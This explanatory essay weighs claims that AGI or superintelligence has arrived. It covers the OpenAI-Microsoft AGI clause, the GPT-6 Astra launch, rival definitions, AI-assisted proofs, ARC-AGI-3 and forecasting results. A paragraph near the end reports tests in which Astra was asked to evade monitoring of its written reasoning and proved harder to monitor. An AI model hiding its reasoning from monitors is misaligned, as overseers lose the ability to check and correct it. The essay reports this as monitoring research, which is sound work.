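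Researchers could gather field evidence by placing the model in twenty mathematics departments for a year, giving it a random sample of everything the staff do, and recording how often someone had to step in. Narayanan's team is running a smaller trial in machine learning. It gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a problem that researchers have worked on for months but not yet made public, so the agents cannot find the answer online. Those researchers then judge the results.

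Speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were about a third of software engineers' work before AI. If AI made that third ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would still take 70% as long as before. Even if coding and debugging took no time, engineers would save only a third of their time. The saving would be much larger if AI could also decide what to build and take responsibility for the result, so a trial would have to include those parts of the job.

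Nobody can yet check a forecast of superintelligence in 2035, but support for it would include steady progress across many fields, signs that skill at provable problems carries over to work that can't be checked automatically, and a good record on the forecaster's earlier predictions. The forecaster should also say in advance what would count against the forecast, such as models still needing help with routine research in 2033.

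For a superintelligence to remake the world, people would also have to give it control of laboratories and factories, or it would have to take control. A shortage of intelligence would also have to be what holds progress back. In medicine the limit is often something else, such as clinical trials, which Narayanan points out can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (Donovan, 2025) similarly argues that a superintelligence would still need new observations of the world. Evidence on these premises would come from the history of earlier technologies, from how organisations use AI now, and from tests of whether AI systems evade their controls; a proof about prime numbers provides almost no evidence on them.

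The probabilities of successive steps multiply, so someone who gives the forecast for 2035 a 50% chance, and thinks such a machine would remake the world in half of those cases, should put the chance of both at 25%. The world could also change enormously without superintelligence, as Narayanan expects.

Narayanan, Kapoor, Newport and the AI Futures Project made the statements described here before Alpöge's announcement, so the top row of this table shows what their views imply.

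| Claim | Narayanan and Kapoor | Newport | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model proved the theorem | fits their view, since proofs are verifiable | no conflict with his view | fits its view |
| It can do most of a mathematician's work | doubtful, because much of the work is hard to specify | not discussed | to be expected as AI improves |
| Such systems will exceed all experts by 2035 | doubtful, especially against experts who use AI | no, not by enlarging language models | likely |
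| A superintelligence will remake the world | does not follow from capability | a "fairy tale" at present | likely, and soon after the machine arrives |

### The reply from those who expect superintelligence

People who expect superintelligence can point to how quickly some confident dismissals became outdated. In December 2025 Donovan described language models as "fancy predictive text models that are bad at math". Within a year, a language model had helped to settle the most famous problem in mathematics. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* relied partly on leading models' weakness at the first two sets of ARC puzzles. One reader replied to Newport that models had gone from about 2% on the third set in early 2026 to solving it completely by September.

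Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a more alarming conclusion from the theorem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that people had said for three decades that AI solving this problem would be the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares Anthropic to a private company announcing that it has produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet suitable for a weapon but may soon lead to one.

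Yudkowsky and Narayanan both think AI does best where results can be checked, but they disagree about how much of AI research is like that. Narayanan says a model's speed and efficiency can be checked but its creativity cannot. Yet a creative idea for training a model may improve its score, which a lab can measure without a test for creativity. Narayanan would answer that benchmarks make researchers look only where measuring is easy. One of the most important open questions between them is whether the ideas AI still lacks would improve a score.

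The record of failed dismissals should make anyone cautious about saying what a model will never do. It is less useful for predicting the effects of a new ability, and enthusiasts have been wrong about those too. About a decade ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be almost extinct within five years. Narayanan notes that radiologists adopted AI with enthusiasm and their numbers grew. Most of his and Kapoor's argument is about such effects, so Donovan's mistake about mathematics weakens it only slightly.

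The AI Futures Project also disputes that people are near the limits of possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project agrees that some uncertainty is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should fall at the human level. It compares that assumption to learning that the fastest person runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that light goes no faster. The comparison is fair as a warning, but it doesn't show where the limit is in any particular field, and some limits are real, as in weather forecasting.

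Its best argument is that a forecast can be well founded before anybody can check it. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen divided people thinking about the new coronavirus into "growthers", who extrapolated from its spread in Wuhan, and "base-raters", who noted that very bad scenarios are rare and that this one required several unproven assumptions. Waiting for proof is dangerous when growth is exponential. If cases double every three days, 100 cases become about 100,000 in a month.

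The growthers were right about the pandemic, but they had better evidence than anyone has about superintelligence. They could count infections, they understood how a virus spreads, and they could look at earlier pandemics. AI forecasters can measure many trends, but nobody has established how those trends relate to a machine that surpasses every expert. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that probabilities of AI catastrophe are personal judgements, based on neither similar past events nor a precise model.

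The AI Futures Project rightly replies that deep uncertainty does not justify acting as though the danger were zero. Narayanan and Kapoor do not quite do that, since they want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. The two sides differ mainly over what to do before a warning comes. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, while the AI Futures Project fears that the warning would leave too little time to act.

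## Could anyone tell when the goal had been reached?

Any plan that waits for AI to reach a certain level depends on somebody being able to tell when it has. The partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft, which began in 2019, once had a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies tried several ways of deciding when that would be, and removed the clause in April 2026. That September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally thought AGI had arrived.

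### The AGI clause

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the clause's history through OpenAI's announcements and press reports. In 2019 OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing but did not want to become a product company, so it agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft while keeping back AGI itself. The agreement needed a way to distinguish AGI from what came before it, and the Charter's phrase about outperforming people at most economically valuable work was too loose for a contract. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board alone would decide whether AGI had been reached, even though OpenAI stood to gain because that decision would end Microsoft's rights.

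A 2023 agreement protected Microsoft against that. Willison quotes a report by The Information that, under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The figure came from the investors' contracts, not from a theory of intelligence. It makes sense as protection because Microsoft could not lose its rights until OpenAI could pay it in full.

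The test is a poor measure of AI because profit depends on prices and rivals as well as on ability. If a competitor gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's expected profits would collapse even though its own model was just as capable as before. The test also still required judgement, because it was based on the ability to generate profits, which somebody would have had to forecast.

Under the next version of the agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced that October, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement did not name the experts or describe the test they would use. Less now depended on their verdict, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. A positive verdict would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and, if it came before 2030,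 Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

One provision of the 2025 agreement avoided the vagueness by setting thresholds of computing power, which, unlike generality, can be calculated from records. Microsoft could now pursue AGI on its own, but the thresholds would apply to its models if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before any declaration that AGI had been reached.

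In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding had not changed, but both were dropped two months later. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, revenue-share payments continue until 2030 at the same percentage, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and Brockman confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

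Dropping the clause suggests that a date and a cap suited both companies better than a verdict on AGI, even though they had agreed on a panel to give one only six months before. It is weaker evidence that nobody can define AGI, although both companies had strong reasons to do so, because businesses often drop terms that depend on events that are easy to measure. A farmer and a miller, for example, might replace a price that varies with rainfall with a fixed one because neither wants the risk. OpenAI said it wanted flexibility and certainty, and the same amendment let it sell all its products through any cloud provider, so the clause may have been one item in a larger trade.

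The newsletter Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the amendment and Brockman's announcement and suggests considering the two dates together, though it admits that their order doesn't establish a motive. The old terms make suspicion about the timing less plausible than it first seems, because a verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's payments. The company therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early and none to wait until the clause was gone. But the old terms would also have sent the claim to a panel, whereas by September Brockman could make it without anyone being responsible for checking it.

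### What the executives said about Astra

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, emphasizing its ability to operate ordinary computer programs as a person would. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the world's most intelligent model but does not claim that it is AGI. Brockman went further at the press briefing, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026).

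Reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report reproduced in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* by the technology writer Siegler. Brockman had already called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler thought Brockman was treating AGI as the marketing term it had become. He found it a little disappointing, because every headline would carry the phrase while nothing changed overnight.

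Two days before the launch, Altman had used almost the same words as Siegler. He was speaking in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, which Sources' *Trailer* had announced for 1 September. Information Age, an Australian magazine, quotes him as calling AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". But in the same conversation he said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring its arrival would not matter.

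He already held this view while the clause was in force. Tech Trenches notes that he told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". But he has kept using it. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that, at a preview for important customers, he said he expected Astra to invent new things that mattered, and called that "a very AGI-like thing". In the podcast he said that people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI. Describing progress as a continuous ramp removes the argument over whether AGI has been reached, but it doesn't provide another threshold for telling when the goal has been met.

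In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before GPT-6 Astra's launch, Brockman said that OpenAI's founders had once imagined a point when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports him as saying that AGI had come in bits and pieces. If he is right, no single release will ever settle whether AGI has been reached. His account is an honest description of uneven progress, but it also makes his claim very hard to refute.

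Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

### Four definitions and one model

Definitions do exist, and people can hold Astra up against them. Four of the best known give different answers.

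| Definition of AGI | Does Astra meet it? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | probably not | months of unsupervised work in a fair sample of jobs, compared with the people who hold them |
| Google DeepMind's median human | quite possibly | tests of all ten mental faculties on Astra and on a representative group of adults |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score of 100 | probably not | a published score, and a ruling on whether written notes count as memory |
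| Chollet's efficient learner | not shown | success without OpenAI's own memory tools, then on open-ended problems |

OpenAI already has a test that comes fairly close to the Charter's standard of economically valuable work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials for Astra included dozens of other scores but none for GDPval. This is an odd gap in the evidence, given that OpenAI's president has just announced AGI.

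Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside firm, runs its own version of GDPval, which ranks models with Elo ratings, as in chess. OpenAI's Astra scored about 45 points below the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, this means the older model would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra also took far fewer steps per task, 24 against 45, so it may have done worse partly because it stopped sooner. The ranking compares models only with each other, so it can't provide the comparison with people that the Charter requires.

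A high GDPval score would not have been enough. Tech Trenches points out that the test consists of single tasks, which fall well short of jobs held for months. The Charter also makes no exception for physical work, and much of what people earn comes from building, cleaning, driving and looking after one another. Astra can lay out a circuit board in an engineering program, but it cannot rewire a house. The claim that it outperforms people at most paid work therefore looks wrong, and nobody has shown even the narrower claim that it outperforms them at most paid work done at a computer.

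Brockman may have meant OpenAI's looser definition of AGI, systems generally smarter than humans. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) uses that definition. It is easier to satisfy, but Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that it is hard to turn into anything measurable.

DeepMind sets a lower bar, the median human on most cognitive tasks, and there is one good piece of evidence about it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for skill at puzzles. The puzzles are small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person who finished the level. This is a somewhat stiffer standard than the median of everyone who tried,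 because it excludes people who failed the level.

One family of puzzles is far from covering most cognitive tasks. Still, the median adult cannot write a computer program or draft a lease, and Astra's predecessors could already do both. Astra would quite possibly outperform the median adult on most of a long list of mental tasks. The list would have to include tasks that are hard for language models, such as following a conversation among several people in a noisy room or learning the habits of a new workplace over a month. Nobody has published such a comparison, and good tests for some of those abilities did not exist when DeepMind's researchers looked for them in March.

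Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, and a single such failure would refute the claim he was doubting, that Astra matches all human mental abilities. But DeepMind's definition says "most", so a system could fail at hundreds of these things and still meet it.

Hendrycks and colleagues devised their score for this sort of argument, but no one seems to have published an Astra score. The main uncertainty is long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero. A model without long-term memory would fall short of 100 even if it were otherwise perfect.

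Astra has something resembling a memory. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that in Codex, the company's programming tool, Astra can keep notes when a long task outgrows the amount of text it can read at once, and can search the earlier text. The feature was still experimental in September. Hendrycks and colleagues might well dismiss it as a workaround, as they did earlier substitutes for memory. Brockman regards the difference between such a workaround and real memory as a detail. He told Stratechery that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt, and that writing notes on a scratchpad had gone "unreasonably far".

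Both positions are reasonable, and tests could reduce the disagreement. For example, an AI assistant could meet 300 clients over six months and then have to recall what each one dislikes, including things that did not seem worth writing down. It will do about as well as a decent human assistant if notes are as good as memory, but should fail more often as the months pass if they are only a workaround. Until somebody runs a trial like this, two graders could watch Astra do the same things and give it scores up to ten points apart.

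Chollet's definition requires learning as efficiently as humans do, and Astra's score on ARC Prize's games depends on the interface. With the standard interface, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, Astra scored 62.7%. With an interface that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, so Astra does not meet that criterion.

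One could argue that this rule is unfair, because people keep their train of thought between moves, while an interface that wipes a model's reasoning handicaps it. The comparison with the 500 members of the public used the more generous interface. But a score obtained that way partly reflects the interface as well as the model. According to TechRepublic, Nvidia got Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to score 100% by adding elaborate memory and tools, when the model alone managed roughly 30%.

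ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games, but says that Astra has closed this gap. It calls the result a major milestone, but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life, and they measure efficiency only by the number of moves. Chollet's formula divides by the learner's prior knowledge as well as its practice. People who have played video games for years also start with an advantage, but they have read far less than Astra was trained on, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that training was relevant to the games.

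The consultancy Forrester wrote down its criteria for AGI beforehand, as critics of the term usually ask. In August 2025 it described a first stage of AGI that acts effectively within one domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over several days and notices gaps in its own knowledge. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra only just meets this description, because what the model learns disappears at the end of a session. Forrester deserves credit for sticking to its own wording. It also complains that Marcus helped write the definition behind the Hendrycks score but then argued about Astra using the ten requirements from a bet of his instead.

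Yet "under close supervision" is nearly the opposite of the Charter's "highly autonomous". Forrester and a reader of the Charter can therefore disagree about whether Astra is AGI while agreeing about everything it does. Each definition is clear enough that the right tests could show whether a system meets it. The public argument was confused mainly because the people announcing AGI did not say which definition they were using, and because no one had run most of the tests that could settle the question.

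### Whether superintelligence would be easier to recognise

Astra is hard to classify partly because it is a borderline case under several of these definitions. A superintelligence that beat people by a wide margin at nearly everything, including physical work, would easily meet all four.

A wide margin is also much easier to detect. Suppose that experts correctly diagnose 60% of difficult medical cases and an AI system 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, testers would need about 350 cases for the experts and another 350 for the system. If the system were right 95% of the time, they would need about 20 for each. Both figures assume that someone eventually learns the right diagnosis, and a wider margin doesn't make that any easier.

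In some fields, even very clever answers are easy to check. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, even if the proof is too long for any person to read. A spectator who does not understand a chess program's moves can still see that it has won. Anyone can see whether a bridge stands, and a trial can show whether a vaccine prevents a disease. In all these cases, people could recognise superhuman ability while understanding very little of how the machine achieved the result.

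Applying DeepMind's standard for superintelligence directly would mean hiring tens of thousands of experts for ten years, which nobody is going to do. Long-standing problems also offer a rough substitute for that test, because whole fields have already spent decades failing to solve them. If a machine solved one such problem after another, that would be fairly direct evidence that it met the standard, at least in fields where such problems exist and people can check the solutions.

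Other work has no such check. Brockman told Stratechery that he was drawn to AI by Turing's idea of a machine that learns, because such a machine might find solutions that people could not. His examples included how to get along better as a society and how to make sure that everyone benefits from AI. Suppose a machine proposed a new pension system that most economists thought foolish. Either the machine or the economists could be right, and the results would take forty years to come in. Even then, there would be no otherwise identical country that had kept the old system to compare them with. People also disagree about what a good result would be, and making the machine more intelligent would not remove that disagreement.

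Exams also stop working once models know more than the examiners, because someone has to know the answers to write the marking scheme. Testers can instead ask judges to compare two models' work, as they do for Elo ratings. This works as long as the judges can tell which is better. If both models wrote legal arguments too subtle for any lawyer to assess, the judges would be choosing by style, and the more persuasive model would get the higher rating.

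One response is to inspect a system's reasoning when people can't judge its answer directly. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests where the model was asked to evade monitoring. The company thinks this is partly because Astra solves problems in fewer written steps. It also says the model still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require, so the method has not failed yet. But if models need to write down less as they become more able, there will be less reasoning to inspect.

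Another option is to let AI do the checking. Earlier models already played a significant part in supervising Astra's training. This may be the only practical way to examine millions of pages of work. If checking an answer is easier than finding it, a weaker and better understood model could do the checking. Otherwise, people would need some separate reason to trust the checker's results.

People would therefore probably recognize superintelligence one field at a time, starting with mathematics and programming, where superhuman ability would be hard to deny. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually every domain, and the last domains to be confirmed would be those in which people are least able to judge the work. A company could correctly announce a superhuman mathematician years before anyone knew whether the same system made good decisions about pensions.

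## What the results of 2025 and 2026 show about the larger goal

Superhuman ability is easiest to recognise in mathematics, where AI advanced very quickly in 2026. Williams dates the start to 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a fairly well-known open problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September the company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar prize. In October it released 372 results in a single day, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's count (2026). Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, six months after the first announcement.

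Some people take these results as a sign that superintelligence is close, and others as a sign that mathematics is unusual. Both could be partly right, because a result can show greater skill without showing greater generality.

### The theorems and the people behind them

Alpöge had worked with Claude for months. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, he says that he had Claude work with him on combining two quite different ideas in a simplified "toy" version of the problem, and that he guided the work to the corresponding place in the real one. After that, he says, Claude began to leave him in awe. An older argument had settled a simpler, related hypothesis, but it relied on a feature that is hard to find in the whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating that feature with an enormously long chain of operations called theta lifts. Alpöge's timeline covers about six weeks, from a related OpenAI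 result on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November.

Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks current AI could not have done it alone. He argues that if AGI had arrived, the process would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. This is a fair reading of the proof but less convincing as a claim about AI in general, since other results that autumn needed far less help. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, a guide to the reactions, cites a Quanta report that OpenAI got most of its October results from a single prompt.

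The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is another useful case. It concerns whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about a random string of bits with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains how this becomes a question about polynomials:

1. After T looks, the quantum computer's chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T.
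2. The conjecture is that if this polynomial varies much, some single bit has a large influence on it, so that flipping the bit noticeably changes the value on average.
3. An ordinary computer can therefore read that bit, find the next influential one, and carry on until the value hardly varies. By then it knows roughly what the quantum computer would answer, and the number of looks has grown only as a fixed power of T.

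The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran a non-public Anthropic model inside its research system, which produced a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. Specialists had been trying to prove it since 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he does not know how much credit belongs to the model and how much to PSI's system. He also thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. Four researchers who had settled a special case in August read the proof and told PSI that it brings several existing lines of work together "in a rather magical way". On this evidence, the AI was much faster than the field, though it may not have had an idea that people could not have had.

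Another result contradicted what many experts believed. Multiplying two large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^ω steps, and for decades nobody knew the exponent ω. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. In November OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. A system that only repeated expert opinion would have tried to prove that ω is 2. Aaronson had never expected a proof that ω is above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

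### What the computer checks establish

A proof of 17 million lines is too long for anyone to read, so confidence in it depends on how it was checked. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addresses four ways such a proof might mislead.

- The formal statement might not be the real Riemann hypothesis. It came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
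- The code might not run. Dozens of people compiled it, and Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors.
- The code might prove some other theorem. Two independent tools compared what it proves with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
- The checking program might have a bug. Several programs in different languages accepted the proof, and two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

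The checks allow readers to accept the theorem without trusting Anthropic's account, but they do not explain the theorem. If an AI has also written an ordinary paper, the checks do not establish that the paper is correct. Torres cites Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof.

At least some of the strangeness of these proofs came from bad writing, which matters to the question of whether machines are starting to think in ways we cannot follow. In October almost nobody had understood any of OpenAI's new proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture, for much of her career, told Aaronson that the proof introduced a bizarre new code and called it "some alien craziness". But she also found the paper horribly written, and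 Astra answered her questions clearly. A readable exposition of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof appeared within days. On 25 November somebody posted a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof, less than half a per cent of the original length, and computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that version too.

### Whether mathematics generalises

Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an amazing feat of special-purpose brute force that led to little else. The comparison understates what Claude can do, because Deep Blue could only play chess. The year's AI systems have settled problems in number theory, geometry, fluid mechanics and quantum computing, and Claude also writes programs and answers letters.

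His point about resources is much better. Mathlib holds over two million lines of formal mathematics that many people wrote over years, and Lean can immediately check whether each step of a model's proof is valid. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing equivalent. Marcus predicted in 2024 that methods based on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far he has been right. Williams accepts that models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

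Apart from the uranium comparison, Yudkowsky's reply is about selection. Until November, one could suspect that AI was solving only those famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That suspicion no longer holds, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. The argument works for the level of AI's mathematics. It is weaker for generality, because a test chosen in advance may still not measure generality. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a machine that was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converted the solar system into computing equipment to do it. Alpöge and Claude solved the problem without resources on that scale. People had come to think that only a superintelligence could solve it, and they seem to have overestimated how broad an intelligence it required.

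Marcus also notes that Anthropic's shares barely moved in after-hours trading. The share price is weak evidence about intelligence, because companies cannot easily make money from a theorem.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Chollet's latest puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, come closer to testing generality because the player has never seen the game before. ARC Prize designed them to test whether a player can explore, build a model of how the game works, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Astra did all this partly by writing down the rules in a private shorthand. In one game, it noted the level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of the moving parts.

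Astra's two launch scores showed that results depend heavily on whether the software around the model preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's "provider adapter" preserves it, unlike the standard set-up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports newer results with the same gap between the two set-ups.

| Model | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
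| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the software, but that headline overstates the software's role. According to ARC Prize, the adapter saves the model's own reasoning and supplies no knowledge of the games, so the skill at playing them has to come from the model. OpenAI made the same argument about an earlier model in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The amount of reasoning also matters. With the standard set-up, Astra's score fell from 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting to 38.6% at medium, while with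 the adapter it stayed above 98% at both. Apparently a model that keeps losing its earlier reasoning can make up for some of the loss by reasoning more each time.

A modest model can also score well with the help of clever software. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on an open model, compressed to run on one graphics card without internet access. Its agents try a few moves, then write confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts into files they can consult later. The entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. That is higher than Astra's standard score, but the two sets of games differ, so the scores don't show which system is better.

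Believers see a weakness that engineers fixed within months, while critics see people supplying, through the software's design, some of the intelligence that the test was meant to find in the machine. Marcus, who had argued for years that AI needed such things, was pleased by the symbolic notes. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. The result is some evidence of generality, since the games are new to the models, but only within one family of games.

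ARC Prize is preparing a fourth test for early 2027, which will use tasks that require genuinely new ideas to look for an "invention gap". On ARC Prize's simpler definition of AGI, a problem counts against a machine only if humans can solve it, so ordinary people will need to be able to pass the new test. Most people rarely have new ideas, and Moshkovitz's remark about a completely new code suggests that the best models have already had a few.

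### Predicting events

Forecasting is a better test of breadth than theorems or games, because the questions come from politics, business, science and other topics in the news. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, gives the professionals a lead of 0.26 points per question for May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. The lead was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

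If these points follow Metaculus's usual logarithmic rule, a 20-point lead means that when the bots gave 50% to something that then happened, the professionals typically gave it about 61%. With a lead of 0.26 points, the professionals would typically have given it about 50.1%. In September, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before.

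The AI Futures Project can cite the speed of the change as evidence for its view. But the tie so far is also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. If the bots pull well ahead over the next few rounds and stay there, Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about where the limit lies. If the scores remain level for several years while the models improve at everything else, the limit is probably the uncertainty in the events themselves.

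In this comparison, AI currently performs at about the level of very good professionals across a wide range of subjects, but only at one kind of task, forecasting. As with theorems, people eventually find out whether a forecast was right.

### Ordinary work

Most paid work has no such moment. GDPval is the natural test for this work, but OpenAI had not reported a result for Astra as of late October, nearly two months after the model's launch, according to EconoTimes (2026).

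Two results from the autumn of 2025 show how much AI performance depends on whether the work is a single task or a whole project. On GDPval, graders judged the best model's output at least as good as a professional's in nearly half of the tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects, such as designing a game or editing a video, and the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a client would accept. Both figures predate current models, so they don't show what agents can do today. The gap between them still matters when a company announces a high score on short tasks, because GDPval provides a well-defined piece of work with the necessary files, while a freelance project has several stages, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the whole.

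More recent evidence on longer, open-ended work is limited. OpenAI's figures for its own agents cover research tasks of a few hours. Paktechstan reported a trial in December in which AI agents ran 15 real businesses for 77 hours and lost money with every one. Three days is very little time to judge a business, and the result would be more informative if it were compared with the takings of human managers who had started from the same position.

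Some AI agents can now learn during a task, which qualifies critics' frequent claim that models cannot learn on the job. The claim was true of GPT-5, which scored zero for storing long-term memories. But Frieder's agents learned the rules of unfamiliar games over nine hours of play, without any training on those games, and kept what they had learned in files. Their success is only weak evidence that notes will be enough for the learning a new employee does, which continues for months and draws on colleagues' hints and half-noticed habits as well as rules that anyone could write down.

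The employment figures for 2026 are mixed.

- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- In France, the central bank found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number employed.
- In Canada, the national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

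The Canadian finding suggests that something other than AI may be reducing the hiring of young people. If hiring fell by 12% in jobs exposed to AI and by 10% in other jobs, only the extra two points would count as the effect of AI in a simple comparison.

Employment figures are poor evidence of how intelligent AI is. A very able system changes nothing in an office that has not adopted it, and employers may stop hiring juniors because of what they expect AI to do next year. These studies measure how far AI has spread through the economy, not the level or generality of its abilities. Someone who expects superintelligence can read the American figure as the first sign of mass replacement, and a critic can read all three as the early effects of an ordinary technology. The studies do count against the claim that AI is already doing most of the world's paid work.

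### What each side predicted

If one side had a good record of forecasts, that would be a reason to trust it about the future. Here are some forecasts whose dates have passed or nearly passed, or that events have overtaken.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, head of xAI, in April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025 | missed on any ordinary reading |
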